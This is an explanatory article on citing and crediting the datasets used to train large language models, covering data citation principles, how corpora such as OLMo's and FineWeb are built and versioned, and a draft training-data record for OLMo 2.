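# Data citation for AI training data: crediting datasets and tracing their influence on a model

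## What a data citation does and how a training corpus is made

Data citation is the practice of formally referencing a dataset, as scholars do with a book or an article. The reference gives the dataset's contributors, version and identifier so that other people can find the data, check them and credit whoever made them. Researchers developed the practice for survey files, gene sequences and similar material. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also depend on data. Developers train them on trillions of words, most of them copied from the web. The material used across all stages of training is the model's training corpus. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters. As Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), nothing connects these numbers to the original texts unless someone builds the link.

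Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, asked how these models should cite data so that readers can check claims and trace where information came from, and so that the people who created and curated the data get credit. Citation already serves these three purposes in scholarship. Verification lets a reader who doubts a figure check it against its source. Credit acknowledges someone's contribution, and a research group that can show other people use its data has a better case for further funding. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what was done to them, which lets a reader trace a number back past the paper that quotes it.

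Work on citation in language models has dealt almost entirely with verification, and with text documents rather than datasets. Even there, the results are unreliable. Silvello points to studies in which models cited documents that did not support the claim or that the models had not relied on, and to one in which users over-trusted answers with citations even when the citations were random. A link that supports a sentence also does little for the other two jobs of a citation, because it may lead to a page that copied the figure from somebody else.

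### What a reference to data contains

For a long time, scholarly papers cited data poorly. *Achieving human and machine accessibility of cited data in scholarly publications* (2015) lists the usual habits: a footnote offering the data on request, tables buried in a supplementary PDF, or no data at all. The common standard for data citation is now the *Joint Declaration of Data Citation Principles* (2014) from FORCE11, an open forum on the future of research communication. By 2015, 87 scholarly societies, publishers and other institutions had endorsed the declaration.

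FORCE11's poster of the declaration sorts its eight principles by purpose, function and attributes. Three give the purpose. Data are legitimate products of research, and a data citation deserves the same standing as an article citation (importance). The citation should help to give credit and attribution to all contributors (credit and attribution). Wherever a claim rests on data, the author should cite those data (evidence). Two principles concern function. The citation needs a globally unique identifier that software can act on (unique identification), and it should lead to the data and to whatever documentation a person or machine needs to use them (access). The remaining three are attributes. The identifier and the description should outlive the data (persistence). A later reader should be able to confirm that the version or portion retrieved is the one cited (specificity and verifiability).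 Fields may cite in their own styles as long as their systems can exchange citations (interoperability and flexibility).

The drafters distinguished legal attribution from scholarly attribution. Legal attribution rests on intellectual property and on licences, which set the terms for using the data. Scholarly attribution is part of the system of credit and evaluation by which researchers make their reputations. A dataset in the public domain may carry no legal duty of attribution, but a researcher who used it without citing it would still break a scholarly norm. A company could also comply with every licence in its training corpus without giving the makers of the data any credit that a hiring committee or funder would count.

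The reference below shows how the principles become fields in a citation. It comes from GESIS's *ISSP 2020 "Environment IV"* (2023), the archive page for an international survey of attitudes to the environment.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | ISSP Research Group | Credit |
| Year | 2023 | Dates this version of the file |
| Title | International Social Survey Programme: Environment IV – ISSP 2020 | Names the study |
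| Publisher | GESIS, Cologne | The archive that keeps and distributes the file |
| Study number | ZA7650 | The archive's own catalogue number |
| Version | 2.0.0 | Separates this file from other releases |
| DOI | 10.4232/1.14153 | Leads to the data wherever they now sit |

The last entry is a persistent identifier, a managed name that keeps working when the object moves. A lookup service translates it into the current address, and it should still lead to a descriptive page after an archive has withdrawn the data. The study number does not work this way, and it is the only row in the table that is not among the six core components in CESSDA's *The Anatomy of a Data Citation*, a guide from the European social science data archives.

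The version field matters because releases of the same dataset can differ. GESIS's *International Social Survey Programme Environment IV ISSP 2020* (2022) describes version 1.0.0 of the same survey, which has a different DOI and respondents from 14 countries. Version 2.0.0 has respondents from 28, according to ISSP. The United States, China and India appear only in version 2.0.0, so readers given only the title could not tell which countries an average covers. Data that change every day need further rules, which are covered later. A version number is typed by a person and doesn't prove that a file is unaltered. That proof, which archivists call fixity, usually takes the form of a checksum, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. The checksum is normally in the metadata behind the identifier, not in the printed reference.

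### From web crawl to training corpus

The survey file has one named creator, one archive and a handful of releases. A training corpus is a different sort of object, as its production shows. The best-documented examples come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its OLMo models along with the data and code behind them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts at nearly every step.

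The first step is crawling the web. Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the public web and releases the copies as periodic snapshots, supplied most of the raw material. The Olmo 3 team took 104 snapshots, ending in December 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. A document here is the text of one page as crawled on one occasion, so a page that several crawls visited appears several times.

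The next step, text extraction, strips out the page's code and layout and keeps the prose. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared two dedicated extraction programs with Common Crawl's ready-made text files. Models trained on the dedicated extractions scored at least 2.5 points higher on a set of 22 tasks. Because extraction tools differ, two corpora can include the same web page but hold different words from it.

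Filtering removes most of what remains. Ettinger and colleagues dropped pages that came from blocklisted addresses, were too short or too long, were full of symbols, repetition or spam phrases, or were not in English. This cut the pool by about 85%, to 38.8 billion documents. Next came deduplication, the removal of exact or near copies. Exact copies made up 67% of the pool, and removing them left 12.8 billion documents. Near copies, such as an article that two sites carry under different headers, made up 23% of those. From each cluster of near copies, the team kept the one the crawler had fetched most recently. A last pass cut repeated strings of 500 bytes or more from inside documents, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

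Developers also grade pages for quality automatically. The web text in OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3, comes from DCLM-Baseline, a dataset by Li and colleagues. They began with 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and kept 3.8 trillion tokens, under 2%. A small classifier did much of the selection by scoring pages on their resemblance to a set of good examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes these examples as machine-written instructions and answers from a collection named OpenHermes 2.5, together with top-voted replies from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The people who wrote those replies helped shape the corpus whether or not any of their posts are in it, and a list of training documents would not record that contribution.

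Mixing sets how much of each source the model sees. For Olmo 3, the team trained many very small models on different mixes, fitted a statistical model to predict how any mix would perform, and searched for the best one. The resulting mix differs greatly from the raw pool. Code grew from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mix, through repetition. Web pages shrank from 8.14 trillion to 4.51 trillion, and Wikipedia with its sister project Wikibooks from 3.69 billion to 2.51 billion. A dataset can therefore be in the published pool even though the model never saw many of its documents, so "we drew on dataset X" may mean that the model was trained on only part of it.

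Training runs in stages, each with its own data. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses a broad mass of text. Many developers now follow it with mid-training, a shorter stage on more specialised material such as mathematics and code. Post-training comes last and turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then on problems whose solutions a program can check. The boundaries between stages are loose, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition.

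*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports the size of the full training corpus of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an Ai2 model with 32 billion parameters.

| Stage | Main contents | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, code, academic papers, mathematics, Wikipedia | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training (new sources only) | Instruction data, questions and answers, mathematics | 81 million | 34 billion |
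| Post-training | Example answers, compared answers, checkable problems | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |
| Total | | 3,164 million | 4,611 billion |

These totals depend on the program used to split text into tokens. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, used a different one and counted 3.9 trillion tokens in the same pretraining data. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 6.6 trillion tokens, more than the corpus contains, so it processed a good part of the corpus more than once. Its mid-training consisted of four separate runs, three on 100 billion tokens each and one on 300 billion, and the team averaged the four resulting models into one.

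### Inclusion, influence and credit

Asking which data are "behind" a model's answer can mean several things. Suppose a laboratory measures the melting point of a new compound and publishes the result in a PDF that consists mostly of tables. An encyclopedia article repeats the figure, and a news story mentions it in passing. A developer then builds a corpus with a filter like one that Ettinger and colleagues used, which discards PDFs that are more than 30% tables. The corpus includes the article and the story but not the laboratory's paper. Later, a user asks a model trained on this corpus for the melting point, and it answers correctly.

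Inclusion means that a dataset or document was part of the training corpus, as both the article and the story were. Influence is how much the model's behaviour would change if the developer had left those data out. If a model trained without the article gets the melting point wrong, but one trained without the story still gets it right, then the article influenced this answer and the story did not. Credit is a judgement about who deserves acknowledgement, and no measurement of the model could settle how to divide it. Most people would give the largest share to the laboratory, even though its paper was never in the corpus. The encyclopedia's editors also have some claim as curators, meaning people who select, clean, label or document data, whether or not they created them.

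Of the three, inclusion is a matter of record-keeping. Influence is harder to establish because it is defined by an experiment that hardly anyone can run. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats the effect of removing an example as the gold standard, but describes exact computation as infeasible because every example would need its own training run. Ettinger and colleagues report that training their 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days on 1,024 processors and cost about $2.75 million. Testing the influence of one document in a corpus of billions would cost roughly the same amount.

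Researchers estimate influence instead, and their estimates show that the passages stating a fact are not always the ones that most influence a model's answer about it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) looked for the training passages behind a model's answers to factual prompts. An old keyword-ranking method was better at finding passages that state the fact. Their own method, which compares how a passage and an answer would each shift the model's parameters, was better at finding passages that made the right answer more probable after an extra training step on them. Many of those passages did state the fact, while others only reinforced common names or typical kinds of relation. The influential passages and the passages stating the fact overlapped more as models grew and trained for longer. Because the test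 adds a training step and removes no data, it is only a proxy for influence in the strict sense, but it gives reason to be wary of treating a matching passage as a cause.

Silvello says that methods for tracing the influence of training data on a model require a lot of computation, are approximate, and do not yield "anything resembling a citation" in the scholarly sense. That seems fair, since they usually produce a ranked list of passages with scores but no creator, version or identifier. Silvello defines a training-data citation as a mapping from an output to the training items that shaped it, with a weight for each item. How to define that mapping rigorously and compute it efficiently at the scale of current models is an open problem. Searching the corpus for matching text does not solve it. Liu and colleagues, whose OLMoTrace tool does this for the OLMo models, warn against reading the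 matches as causes or as citations. Silvello would start with the data that a model retrieves while it is answering, because the source is still available at that point.

Silvello considers citation of training data realistic only for open models with documented corpora. That limit does seem to apply to outsiders, but developers of closed models hold their own corpora, and Liu and colleagues note that their tool would work for any model whose provider has the full training data. Documentation also varies in detail. Walsh and colleagues list seven sources for OLMo 2's pretraining data, which is enough to write seven references, but one of them, DCLM-Baseline, accounts for about 95% of the tokens and holds 2.95 billion web pages.

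## Naming the exact version of a dataset

The version number in the ISSP reference works because GESIS issues a new file only occasionally. But sensor networks and web archives change constantly, and researchers usually analyse a selection from them. A written description may not be enough to recover that selection. Rauber, Gößwein and colleagues (2021), in *Precisely and Persistently Identifying and Citing Arbitrary Subsets of Dynamic Data*, give the example of measurements "from January 7 to June 12", which may or may not include the end dates.

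The Research Data Alliance, an international association that promotes the sharing of research data, maintains a method for citing data that change. Researchers cite the query that selected the data instead of a copy of the result. If an archive can restore its holdings to any past date, running the same query on the holdings from the original date returns the same data. The alliance published the first version of the method in 2015. Rauber and Parsons revised it with their working group in *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data* (2025), reducing the fourteen recommendations to twelve but keeping the core requirements.

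### How a stored query works

An archive that follows the recommendations does the following:

1. It timestamps every addition, correction and deletion, and keeps the earlier state of whatever changed.
2. When a researcher selects data and wants to cite them, it stores the query and the time of the selection.
3. It sorts the result by a fixed rule, so that the same records always come back in the same order.
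4. It computes a checksum of the sorted result.
5. It gives the query a persistent identifier. Anyone who later runs the same query and gets the same result receives the existing identifier. If the data have changed and the result differs, the archive issues a new one.
6. On request, it runs the query again on the data as they stood at the stored time, and compares the new checksum with the old one.

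A database can preserve its earlier versions with two extra columns that record when each row entered and when it left. The state at time *t* consists of the rows that had entered by *t* and had not yet left. A correction marks the old row as having left and enters a new one. If an archive receives a page on 1 March and corrects it on 10 March, a query for the data as of 5 March still returns the uncorrected page, while the same query on today's data returns the corrected one.

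The archive takes on a long commitment, because whenever it moves to a new database, it has to translate every stored query and check that each one still returns the same data. Rauber and colleagues report that several early adopters implemented only some of the recommendations.

### Testing the method on a filtered web corpus

Suppose a team selects a training set from an archived copy of Common Crawl's October 2021 snapshot. The team keeps the English pages, then keeps those that a classifier scores highly for quality, then removes near copies. The settings below for language and near copies come from Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which documents a public corpus of 18.5 trillion tokens of English web text. Hugging Face is a company whose website, the Hub, hosts openly shared models and datasets. It deliberately avoided classifiers that judge quality by resemblance to a set of good examples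 when making FineWeb, so the quality step follows Li and colleagues.

The recommendations limit queries to functions "that can be deterministically re-computed across different technical infrastructure implementations", such as selecting rows and columns. Rauber and Parsons advise computing similarity scores and averages in later processing rather than inside the query, because the results may depend on the software and its numerical accuracy.

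It is easy to identify the crawl a FineWeb record came from, because every record includes the crawl's name, the time the page was fetched and Common Crawl's identifier for the page.

The language filter is a small classifier that scores each page from 0 to 1, and Hugging Face dropped pages below 0.65. Running the classifier inside the query would break the rule, but comparing a stored score with 0.65 would not. FineWeb stores the score of each page it kept, such as 0.948729 for its sample record. Re-running the selection would also require the archive to keep the scores of the rejected pages, which FineWeb leaves out.

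Storing the score also solves the problem for the quality classifier, where recomputing is riskier. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A neural classifier adds up many numbers for every page. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a graphics processor (GPU) typically repeats its own result, but two GPU designs need not add in the same order. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that the number of pages processed at once can also slightly change the result for the same page.

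These differences can become large when a model writes long answers, because one changed word alters everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 5.78% in one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest when the model ran on two GPUs. A classifier only returns a score, which would probably change in the last few decimals, so only pages very close to the threshold would cross it. But even one such page would change the checksum, and a reader who saw the mismatch could not tell whether rounding or a missing page had caused it.

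FineWeb removes near copies with a method called MinHash, which breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words. It then applies 112 hash functions, each of which turns every run into a number, and keeps the smallest number from each function. Pages that share many runs will also share many of these smallest numbers. The method divides the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as copies if all eight numbers match in any group. If *s* is the number of runs found in both pages divided by the number found in at least one of them, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 92% when *s* is 0.8 and 5% when it is 0.5.

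MinHash chooses its hash functions using a random seed. If the seed is recorded, MinHash should give the same matches on any machine, because it needs only whole-number arithmetic. But whether a page is kept also depends on all the other pages in the comparison. When FineWeb's maintainers compared pages across all the crawls at once, about 4 trillion tokens remained. They then compared pages only within each crawl, and the corpus they released that way had 15 trillion. An error in an earlier step can also change which pages are kept. Suppose page B resembles both A and C, which don't resemble each other, and the program treats all three as one cluster and keeps one page. If a rounding difference removes B at the quality step, the program keeps both A and C.

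| Step | Can an archive recompute it exactly? | What the team would have to pin |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the crawl | Yes | Crawl name, timestamp |
| Extract the text | With the same program | Program, version, settings |
| Keep English pages | Yes, from stored scores | Classifier weights, software version, threshold |
| Keep high-quality pages | Yes, from stored scores | As for language, plus number format, batch size and processor type |
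| Remove near copies | Yes, if the input is identical | Hash functions, seed, the whole comparison set, the rule for which copy survives |
| Draw a random sample | Yes, if the input is identical | Seed, generator, order of the pages |

The team could follow the recommendations in two ways. It could cite only the crawl and describe everything else as processing, which is honest but leaves the reader to repeat the scoring and deduplication. Or the archive could store the scores and the duplicate clusters as timestamped data, so that the query only has to look them up. The second way gives the reader the actual training set, provided somebody keeps those intermediate files. Current practice may be moving away from keeping them. Hugging Face (2026) introduced storage without version history for intermediate files, including "processed shards", on the grounds that they "rarely need version control".

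### Hashes, DOIs and numbered releases

Datasets on the Hugging Face Hub are stored in repositories run by Git, a version-control system. Each saved change, or commit, has a hash that Git computes from the contents and the history before it. The hash identifies one state of the files and lets a reader check them. Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* shows that users can request a particular commit, tag or branch when they load a dataset. The default is the "main" branch, according to Hugging Face's *Loading methods*, and its contents change with every update. A paper that gives only a dataset's name probably doesn't record which state its authors used.

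A commit hash identifies a version of a dataset only while the repository keeps its history. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says that the site starts to slow down for a repository after a few thousand commits, and offers a command that irreversibly squashes the history into a fresh start. The maintainers of FineWeb2, a corpus covering more than 1,800 languages, have used this command. The file listing of Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* shows four commits, with a "super-squash" as the latest change to the data. If a paper cited an earlier hash, readers may no longer be able to use it to find the data.

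A DOI is a more lasting way to identify a dataset version. Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* describes a button that assigns a DOI to the current revision of a dataset, with an optional list of authors to credit. A later revision can have its own DOI. Once a dataset has a DOI, its owner must ask the company's support staff to delete, rename or hide it. This protects citations, but it can cause problems for the owner. In the forum thread *Is there a way to delete/hide a published Dataset with assigned DOI?*, a developer had combined several openly licensed datasets and obtained a DOI for the result. The owner of one source then withdrew its licence, and the developer could not take the combined dataset down.

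DataCite, the organisation that registers these DOIs, recommends in *Versioning* that a dataset get a new DOI for major changes and allows it to keep the old one for minor changes. The data's steward decides which changes are major. Under the Research Data Alliance's method, any change in a query's result requires a new identifier.

FineWeb's own release history shows how little a version number may reveal:

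| Version | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | April 2024 | First release |
| 1.1.0 | May 2024 | Reprocessed 11 crawls because of a deduplication bug, added one crawl |
| 1.2.0 | January 2025 | Added eight crawls |
| 1.3.0 | January 2025 | Added about 400 billion tokens missing from nine crawls, removed some domains after a legal notice |
| 1.4.0 | July 2025 | Added six crawls |

In *Regarding to the newly updated indexes(writen as deduplication issues)*, a user, kimcando, asked why fixing the deduplication bug had made the corpus larger. A maintainer replied that the program had removed the correct number of documents from each crawl, but the wrong ones. The true duplicates were shorter than average, so removing them instead left more text. Anyone who trained on the 2022 crawls from version 1.0.0 had a noticeably different dataset from someone who used version 1.1.0, and a count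 of the documents would not have exposed the error.

### What Croissant adds

Croissant is a format for describing machine-learning datasets, developed by the engineering consortium MLCommons. A Croissant file accompanies the data and describes in machine-readable form what the files contain and how to load them. MLCommons (2026) reported in its announcement of version 1.1 that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata and that Common Crawl has adopted the new version. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) requires a creator, a licence and a publication date. It recommends a version number and, for versioned datasets, strongly recommends a checksum for each file.

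The most relevant addition in Croissant 1.1 is machine-readable provenance. A record can identify a file's source, the process that produced it, and the person or program responsible. It can also cover single values, such as who labelled each image in a collection, which could be useful for crediting curators. But a provenance entry like "Automated Labeling Process" only shows that a step took place, and nobody can re-run it as they could a stored query. Croissant can express simple selections in executable form, such as file-name patterns, table columns and text patterns, and these would mostly satisfy the rule on deterministic functions.

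Croissant treats changing data differently from the Research Data Alliance. For what it calls live datasets, MLCommons advises publishers to omit the checksum for any file that is still growing and to keep the same version number when new data arrive without a change in structure. In its example, a file of this year's stock prices grows every day under one version number. MLCommons suggests that users filter by date to reproduce earlier work. Filtering is enough if the publisher only appends data, but a correction to last week's prices would go unnoticed until the file is complete at the end of the year.

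### The case for snapshots

Croissant also recommends version numbers of the form major.minor.patch, which Rauber and Parsons reject as a way of identifying data. In software, a new major number means that programs relying on the old version may break. They argue that data have no equivalent because the importance of a change depends on how somebody later uses the data. Correcting one typo may be trivial for most users and still make somebody's result impossible to reproduce. Archives may attach such numbers as labels, and authors may cite them, but a timestamp must identify the version.

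*From Data to Decision* (2025) describes Deriva-ML, a machine-learning system that gives each dataset a three-part version number and records the matching snapshot of the whole catalogue. When a dataset changes, the system also raises the version number of any dataset that contains it.

Rauber and Parsons also say that archives must not rely on stored exports instead of the method. Exports waste storage by duplicating data, and they delay the use of new data until the next export is ready. An archive may keep them as an extra precaution. It can also get the effect of a "stable release" by storing a query at regular intervals and labelling it.

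These objections to snapshots are weaker for training corpora than for sensor readings. A developer freezes the data before a long training run anyway, so the delay hardly matters. Storage is still a concern, as one copy of FineWeb takes about 50 terabytes. But according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the Hub splits files into unique chunks, so a new release that repeats most of the old one need not take up the full space again. A snapshot also avoids the problem of determinism, because it holds the pages that passed the filter, regardless of rounding. And it doesn't need an institution to keep old queries running for decades, which few teams that release a corpus can promise. Hugging Face keeps earlier FineWeb releases as branches and publishes random samples of the dataset as files.

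A snapshot lacks the query, which shows how somebody selected the data and can be run again on newer data. For a filtered corpus, it seems sensible to publish both the snapshot and the query. A compromise that takes less storage is to keep a list of page identifiers instead of the text. Common Crawl's identifiers take 16 bytes each, so a list for the 9.7 billion documents that Ettinger and colleagues had left after deduplication would come to about 155 gigabytes. Looking up identifiers is deterministic, so the list would fix which pages the team used, though the exact words would still depend on the extraction program.

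Citing a small dataset well takes very little work. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites the DOI of a frozen release and lists a second DOI for the whole series. It also gives the DOI of a superseded release, so that anyone with the older files can tell which version they have.

### When cited data disappear

Archives sometimes have to delete data permanently, usually for legal reasons. They must then remove the record from the history too, not just mark it as deleted. Rauber and Parsons accept this and rely on the checksum to reveal the deletion. Suppose the team's query returned 40 million pages in 2024, and the archive stored the checksum of the sorted result. In 2026 a court orders the archive to erase 12 of those pages. The query still runs without an error at its original timestamp, but it returns 39,999,988 pages. The new checksum doesn't match the stored one, so the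 archive can warn the reader that the data have changed since the paper cited them.

This works only if the sorting is consistent, because the same pages in a different order would also produce a different checksum. A single checksum also doesn't identify which pages are missing. To identify them, the archive needs a checksum for each record, or a list of identifiers that remains available after the text is gone. If hashing the full result would take too much computation, Rauber and Parsons allow a substitute, such as a checksum of file names, sizes and modification times. This would detect a missing file, but it could miss altered text if the file's name, size and modification time stayed the same.

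A version name alone isn't enough to identify the exact data. FineWeb 1.3.0, for example, dropped some domains after a legal notice. If the older branches still contain those domains, anyone can download text that the maintainers chose to remove. If the maintainers removed them from the older branches too, "version 1.2.0" now refers to different data than it did before, and a reader would need an old checksum or commit hash to detect the change.

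An exact reference can still leave out the people who made the data. Rauber and Parsons took the word "citation" out of the 2025 title for this reason. They write that the method does not fully address two of FORCE11's principles, "Importance" and "Credit and Attribution", because these are "very social and cultural considerations". The archive should still generate a citation text with authors, date, title and identifier, and people can use the link from a subset to its parent dataset to document contributions. The working group's remit did not cover how to add up credit across these links.

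## Listing all the datasets behind one model

The citations discussed so far each point to one dataset or a selection from one. A model needs a training-data record that lists all the datasets, versions and processing steps behind it. Earth scientists already struggle to cite long lists of data, and the method they developed is the closest thing in scholarship to such a record.

### When the data outnumber the references

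*Transparency in open science outputs* (Ayliffe, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers in most fields find it hard to cite 100 or more datasets, samples or programs in one paper. Journals cap the number of references and send the rest to a supplement. Citation indexes don't cover supplements, so the people who made the data get no credit and their funders cannot see who used it. Publishers may also stop maintaining the supplement after some years.

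The Research Data Alliance's *Complex Citation Implementation IG Statement of Work* (2025) puts the number of objects behind a single paper at "hundreds to millions" in some disciplines and describes 19 cases. One is a paper in *Monthly Weather Review* that used datasets from three rounds of an international comparison of climate models. Its reference list originally included the proper citation for every dataset, but the list of data was moved to a supplementary PDF during editing, and automated citation trackers missed it.

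Since mid-2015, the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which pools species records from many institutions, has issued a DOI for every download, even one that draws on thousands of datasets. When a paper cites that DOI, GBIF credits every dataset and publisher that contributed. It repeatedly reminds users to cite the DOI, and by July 2023 about 60% of the published papers that used its data did so.

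The Research Data Alliance's *Complex Citation Working Group Recommendation*, approved in April 2025, extends this idea to all disciplines. It proposes a Complex Citation Object, a new type of DOI whose main content is a list of other objects. The author cites this object with one entry in the reference list. Indexing services then "unpack" it and treat every item on the list as if the paper had cited it directly. Ayliffe and colleagues summarise the requirements, and the right-hand column below applies them to a model.

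| Requirement | What it asks of the list | What it would mean for a model |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Enough detail for credit, traceability and transparency | Name every dataset and its version |
| R2 | Attribution that software can act on, object by object | Give identifiers, not a paragraph in a technical report |
| R3 | No credit for the list itself | Citations go to the makers of the datasets |
| R4, R5 | Stable, identifiable, versioned, resolvable, persistent | A corrected list becomes a new version, and the old one stays available |
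| R6, R6.1, R7 | A standard structure, at most two levels of identifiers, persistent ones if possible | One list and its members, with DOIs where they exist |
| R8–R10 | Open, accessible and flexible, with an open licence and sufficient metadata | Anyone can read and reuse the list |

R3 prevents double counting. If the list could collect citations, a paper that used 300 datasets would create a 301st thing to credit, and whoever compiled the list would benefit from other people's work. The limit of two levels most naturally means that the list's DOI is one level and its members' identifiers are the other. An indexing service would then unpack each list once without following the members to their own sources, which keeps counting simple and prevents endless loops.

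The scheme isn't in general use yet. In May 2025 the alliance still had to agree with DataCite on a new resource type and decide which services would do the unpacking. The alliance's technical group held a workshop in November 2025 to standardise the format, according to the Research Data Alliance's *Complex Citation Object Standardization Hackathon* (2026).

### A draft record for OLMo 2

OLMo 2 is a good test because Ai2 has published nearly everything a record would need. The draft record below covers the 7-billion-parameter model and is based on the report by Walsh and colleagues. The pretraining mixture is called olmo-mix-1124, and the mid-training mixture is called dolmino-mix-1124. Dolma, RedPajama and ProofPile II are earlier compilations of training text.

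| Stage | Component | Amount | Its own source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | DCLM-Baseline 1.0 | 3.71 trillion tokens | Common Crawl |
| Pretraining | StarCoder, filtered | 83.0 billion | Permissively licensed code on GitHub |
| Pretraining | peS2o (academic papers) | 58.6 billion | Dolma 1.7 |
| Pretraining | arXiv papers | 20.8 billion | RedPajama or ProofPile II |
| Pretraining | OpenWebMath | 12.2 billion | ProofPile II |
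| Pretraining | Algebraic Stack | 11.8 billion | ProofPile II |
| Pretraining | Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | Dolma 1.7 |
| Mid-training | DCLM-Baseline, filtered again | 47.2% of a 50-billion-token sample | Common Crawl |
| Mid-training | Mathematics, in seven parts | 20.8% | Mostly machine-written |
| Mid-training | FLAN (instructions) | 16.6% | Dolma 1.7 |
| Mid-training | Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 7.1% | Dolma 1.7 |
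| Mid-training | peS2o | 5.9% | Dolma 1.7 |
| Mid-training | Stack Exchange | 2.5% | Site archive of 30 September 2024 |
| Post-training | Example answers | 939,104 prompts | Existing instruction datasets, machine-written examples |
| Post-training | Compared answers | 366,700 prompts | Answers from 20 models, rated by GPT-4o |

Suppose Ai2 turned this into a Complex Citation Object for the base model, leaving out post-training. If the object's members were the two mixtures, the credit would go only to Ai2 and not to the makers of DCLM-Baseline, which supplied about 95% of the pretraining tokens.

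Ai2 could instead list the components directly. There are 16, counting the seven mathematics datasets separately and repeated datasets only once. Li and colleagues would then get their citation for DCLM-Baseline, but the list would omit the mixtures and the sources in the right-hand column. The model was trained on a mixture containing StarCoder, which comes from a collection of GitHub repositories, each with its own programmers. Even if the two levels were counted from below the list, the credit would still not reach any programmer.

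The chain is also uncertain in places. Walsh and colleagues trace the arXiv papers to RedPajama in the caption of one table and to ProofPile II in the text next to it. Both could be right if ProofPile II took its arXiv papers from RedPajama, but then the record needs another level. Someone filling in a form with one box for "source" would have to choose between them and might cite the wrong team.

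GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, is harder still to record. Its training problems make up 2.74 million tokens of the mid-training data, a tiny fraction of the sample. But Ai2 also made 7,924 variants by changing the numbers in the problems, and had a model rewrite the originals as dialogues. Another component, TinyGSM-MIND, is a rewritten version of 11 million machine-written questions in the style of GSM8K, and its 6.48 billion tokens are about an eighth of the sample. Ai2 then used GSM8K again in the last stage of post-training. Listing GSM8K on one line would correctly show that it was included, but would greatly understate how much of the training data goes back to it.

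The amount of each dataset used can also differ between models that share a mixture. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 5% of peS2o during mid-training. One run for the larger models used a 300-billion-token sample that included all of peS2o and repeated Wikipedia four times. A record would have to attach these figures to the link between model and dataset, because they aren't properties of the dataset.

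The record should also list the examples used to train quality classifiers. To choose web pages for mid-training, Ai2 used a classifier from the FineWeb project that scores how educational a page is. Its makers trained it on more than 400,000 pages labelled by Meta's Llama 3 model. These pages should go under a separate heading, such as "used for selection", because listing them as training data would be wrong.

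Even careful developers make mistakes when they write such records by hand. Ai2's dataset page, *OLMo 2 (November 2024) Pretraining set*, lists a total of 3.08 million documents, but its rows add up to 3.08 billion. Software could catch that error by adding up the rows. Under "Citation", the page has only a note that a technical manuscript is forthcoming.

### Is a curated corpus a container or a work?

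The rule that a list earns no credit suits ordinary lists, but it may not suit olmo-mix-1124, a dataset that people download and train on. Ai2 calls it a "collection" and notes that most of it comes from DCLM-Baseline "with no additional filtering". Ai2 did filter the code, dropping repositories with fewer than two GitHub stars, and removed documents with long repeated sequences from the whole mixture. This was real work, but modest compared with the filtering that produced DCLM-Baseline.

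The case for crediting the mid-training mixture is stronger. Walsh and colleagues ran 19 small training experiments, on 130 billion tokens in total, to decide which mathematics data to include. In one, they tested two versions of the machine-written TinyGSM problems on a model that scored 28.5 on a sample of GSM8K questions. The score fell to 25.0 with solutions written as annotated code, but rose to 65.5 with similar material rewritten in ordinary language. The rewritten run used about twice as many tokens, so the comparison isn't exact, but size alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The curators' choice of format made the data useful, so it seems unreasonable to treat the mixture as only a container for other datasets.

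The argument against crediting compilations is that it could bring back the problem of the supplement. If everyone cites only the mixture, its parts get no credit, and a team could collect citations for 16 datasets by bundling them. Two of the Research Data Alliance's cases, both from agriculture, address this problem. In one, researchers publish compilations of previously published soil profiles, and the alliance notes that the original authors' rights should be respected. In the other, a set of tables shares one DOI, but people can cite a single table as they would a chapter in a book.

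Comparing training data to a book seems right to me. An edited volume has editors and its chapters have authors, and a bibliography is neither an edited volume nor a chapter.

 

Ai2 could give each mixture its own DOI, with its curators as authors, and keep the record as a separate list that receives no credit itself. The list would then have 18 entries, for the two mixtures and their 16 components. An indexing service would give each entry one citation, so GSM8K would get the same number as DCLM-Baseline. How to divide credit among them is a separate question.

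The author names listed under a DOI also need checking. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Change authors of citation with DOI*, a user found that the generated citation for a group's dataset named only the person who had uploaded it. Hugging Face has since let maintainers edit the author list.

### Formats that could hold the record

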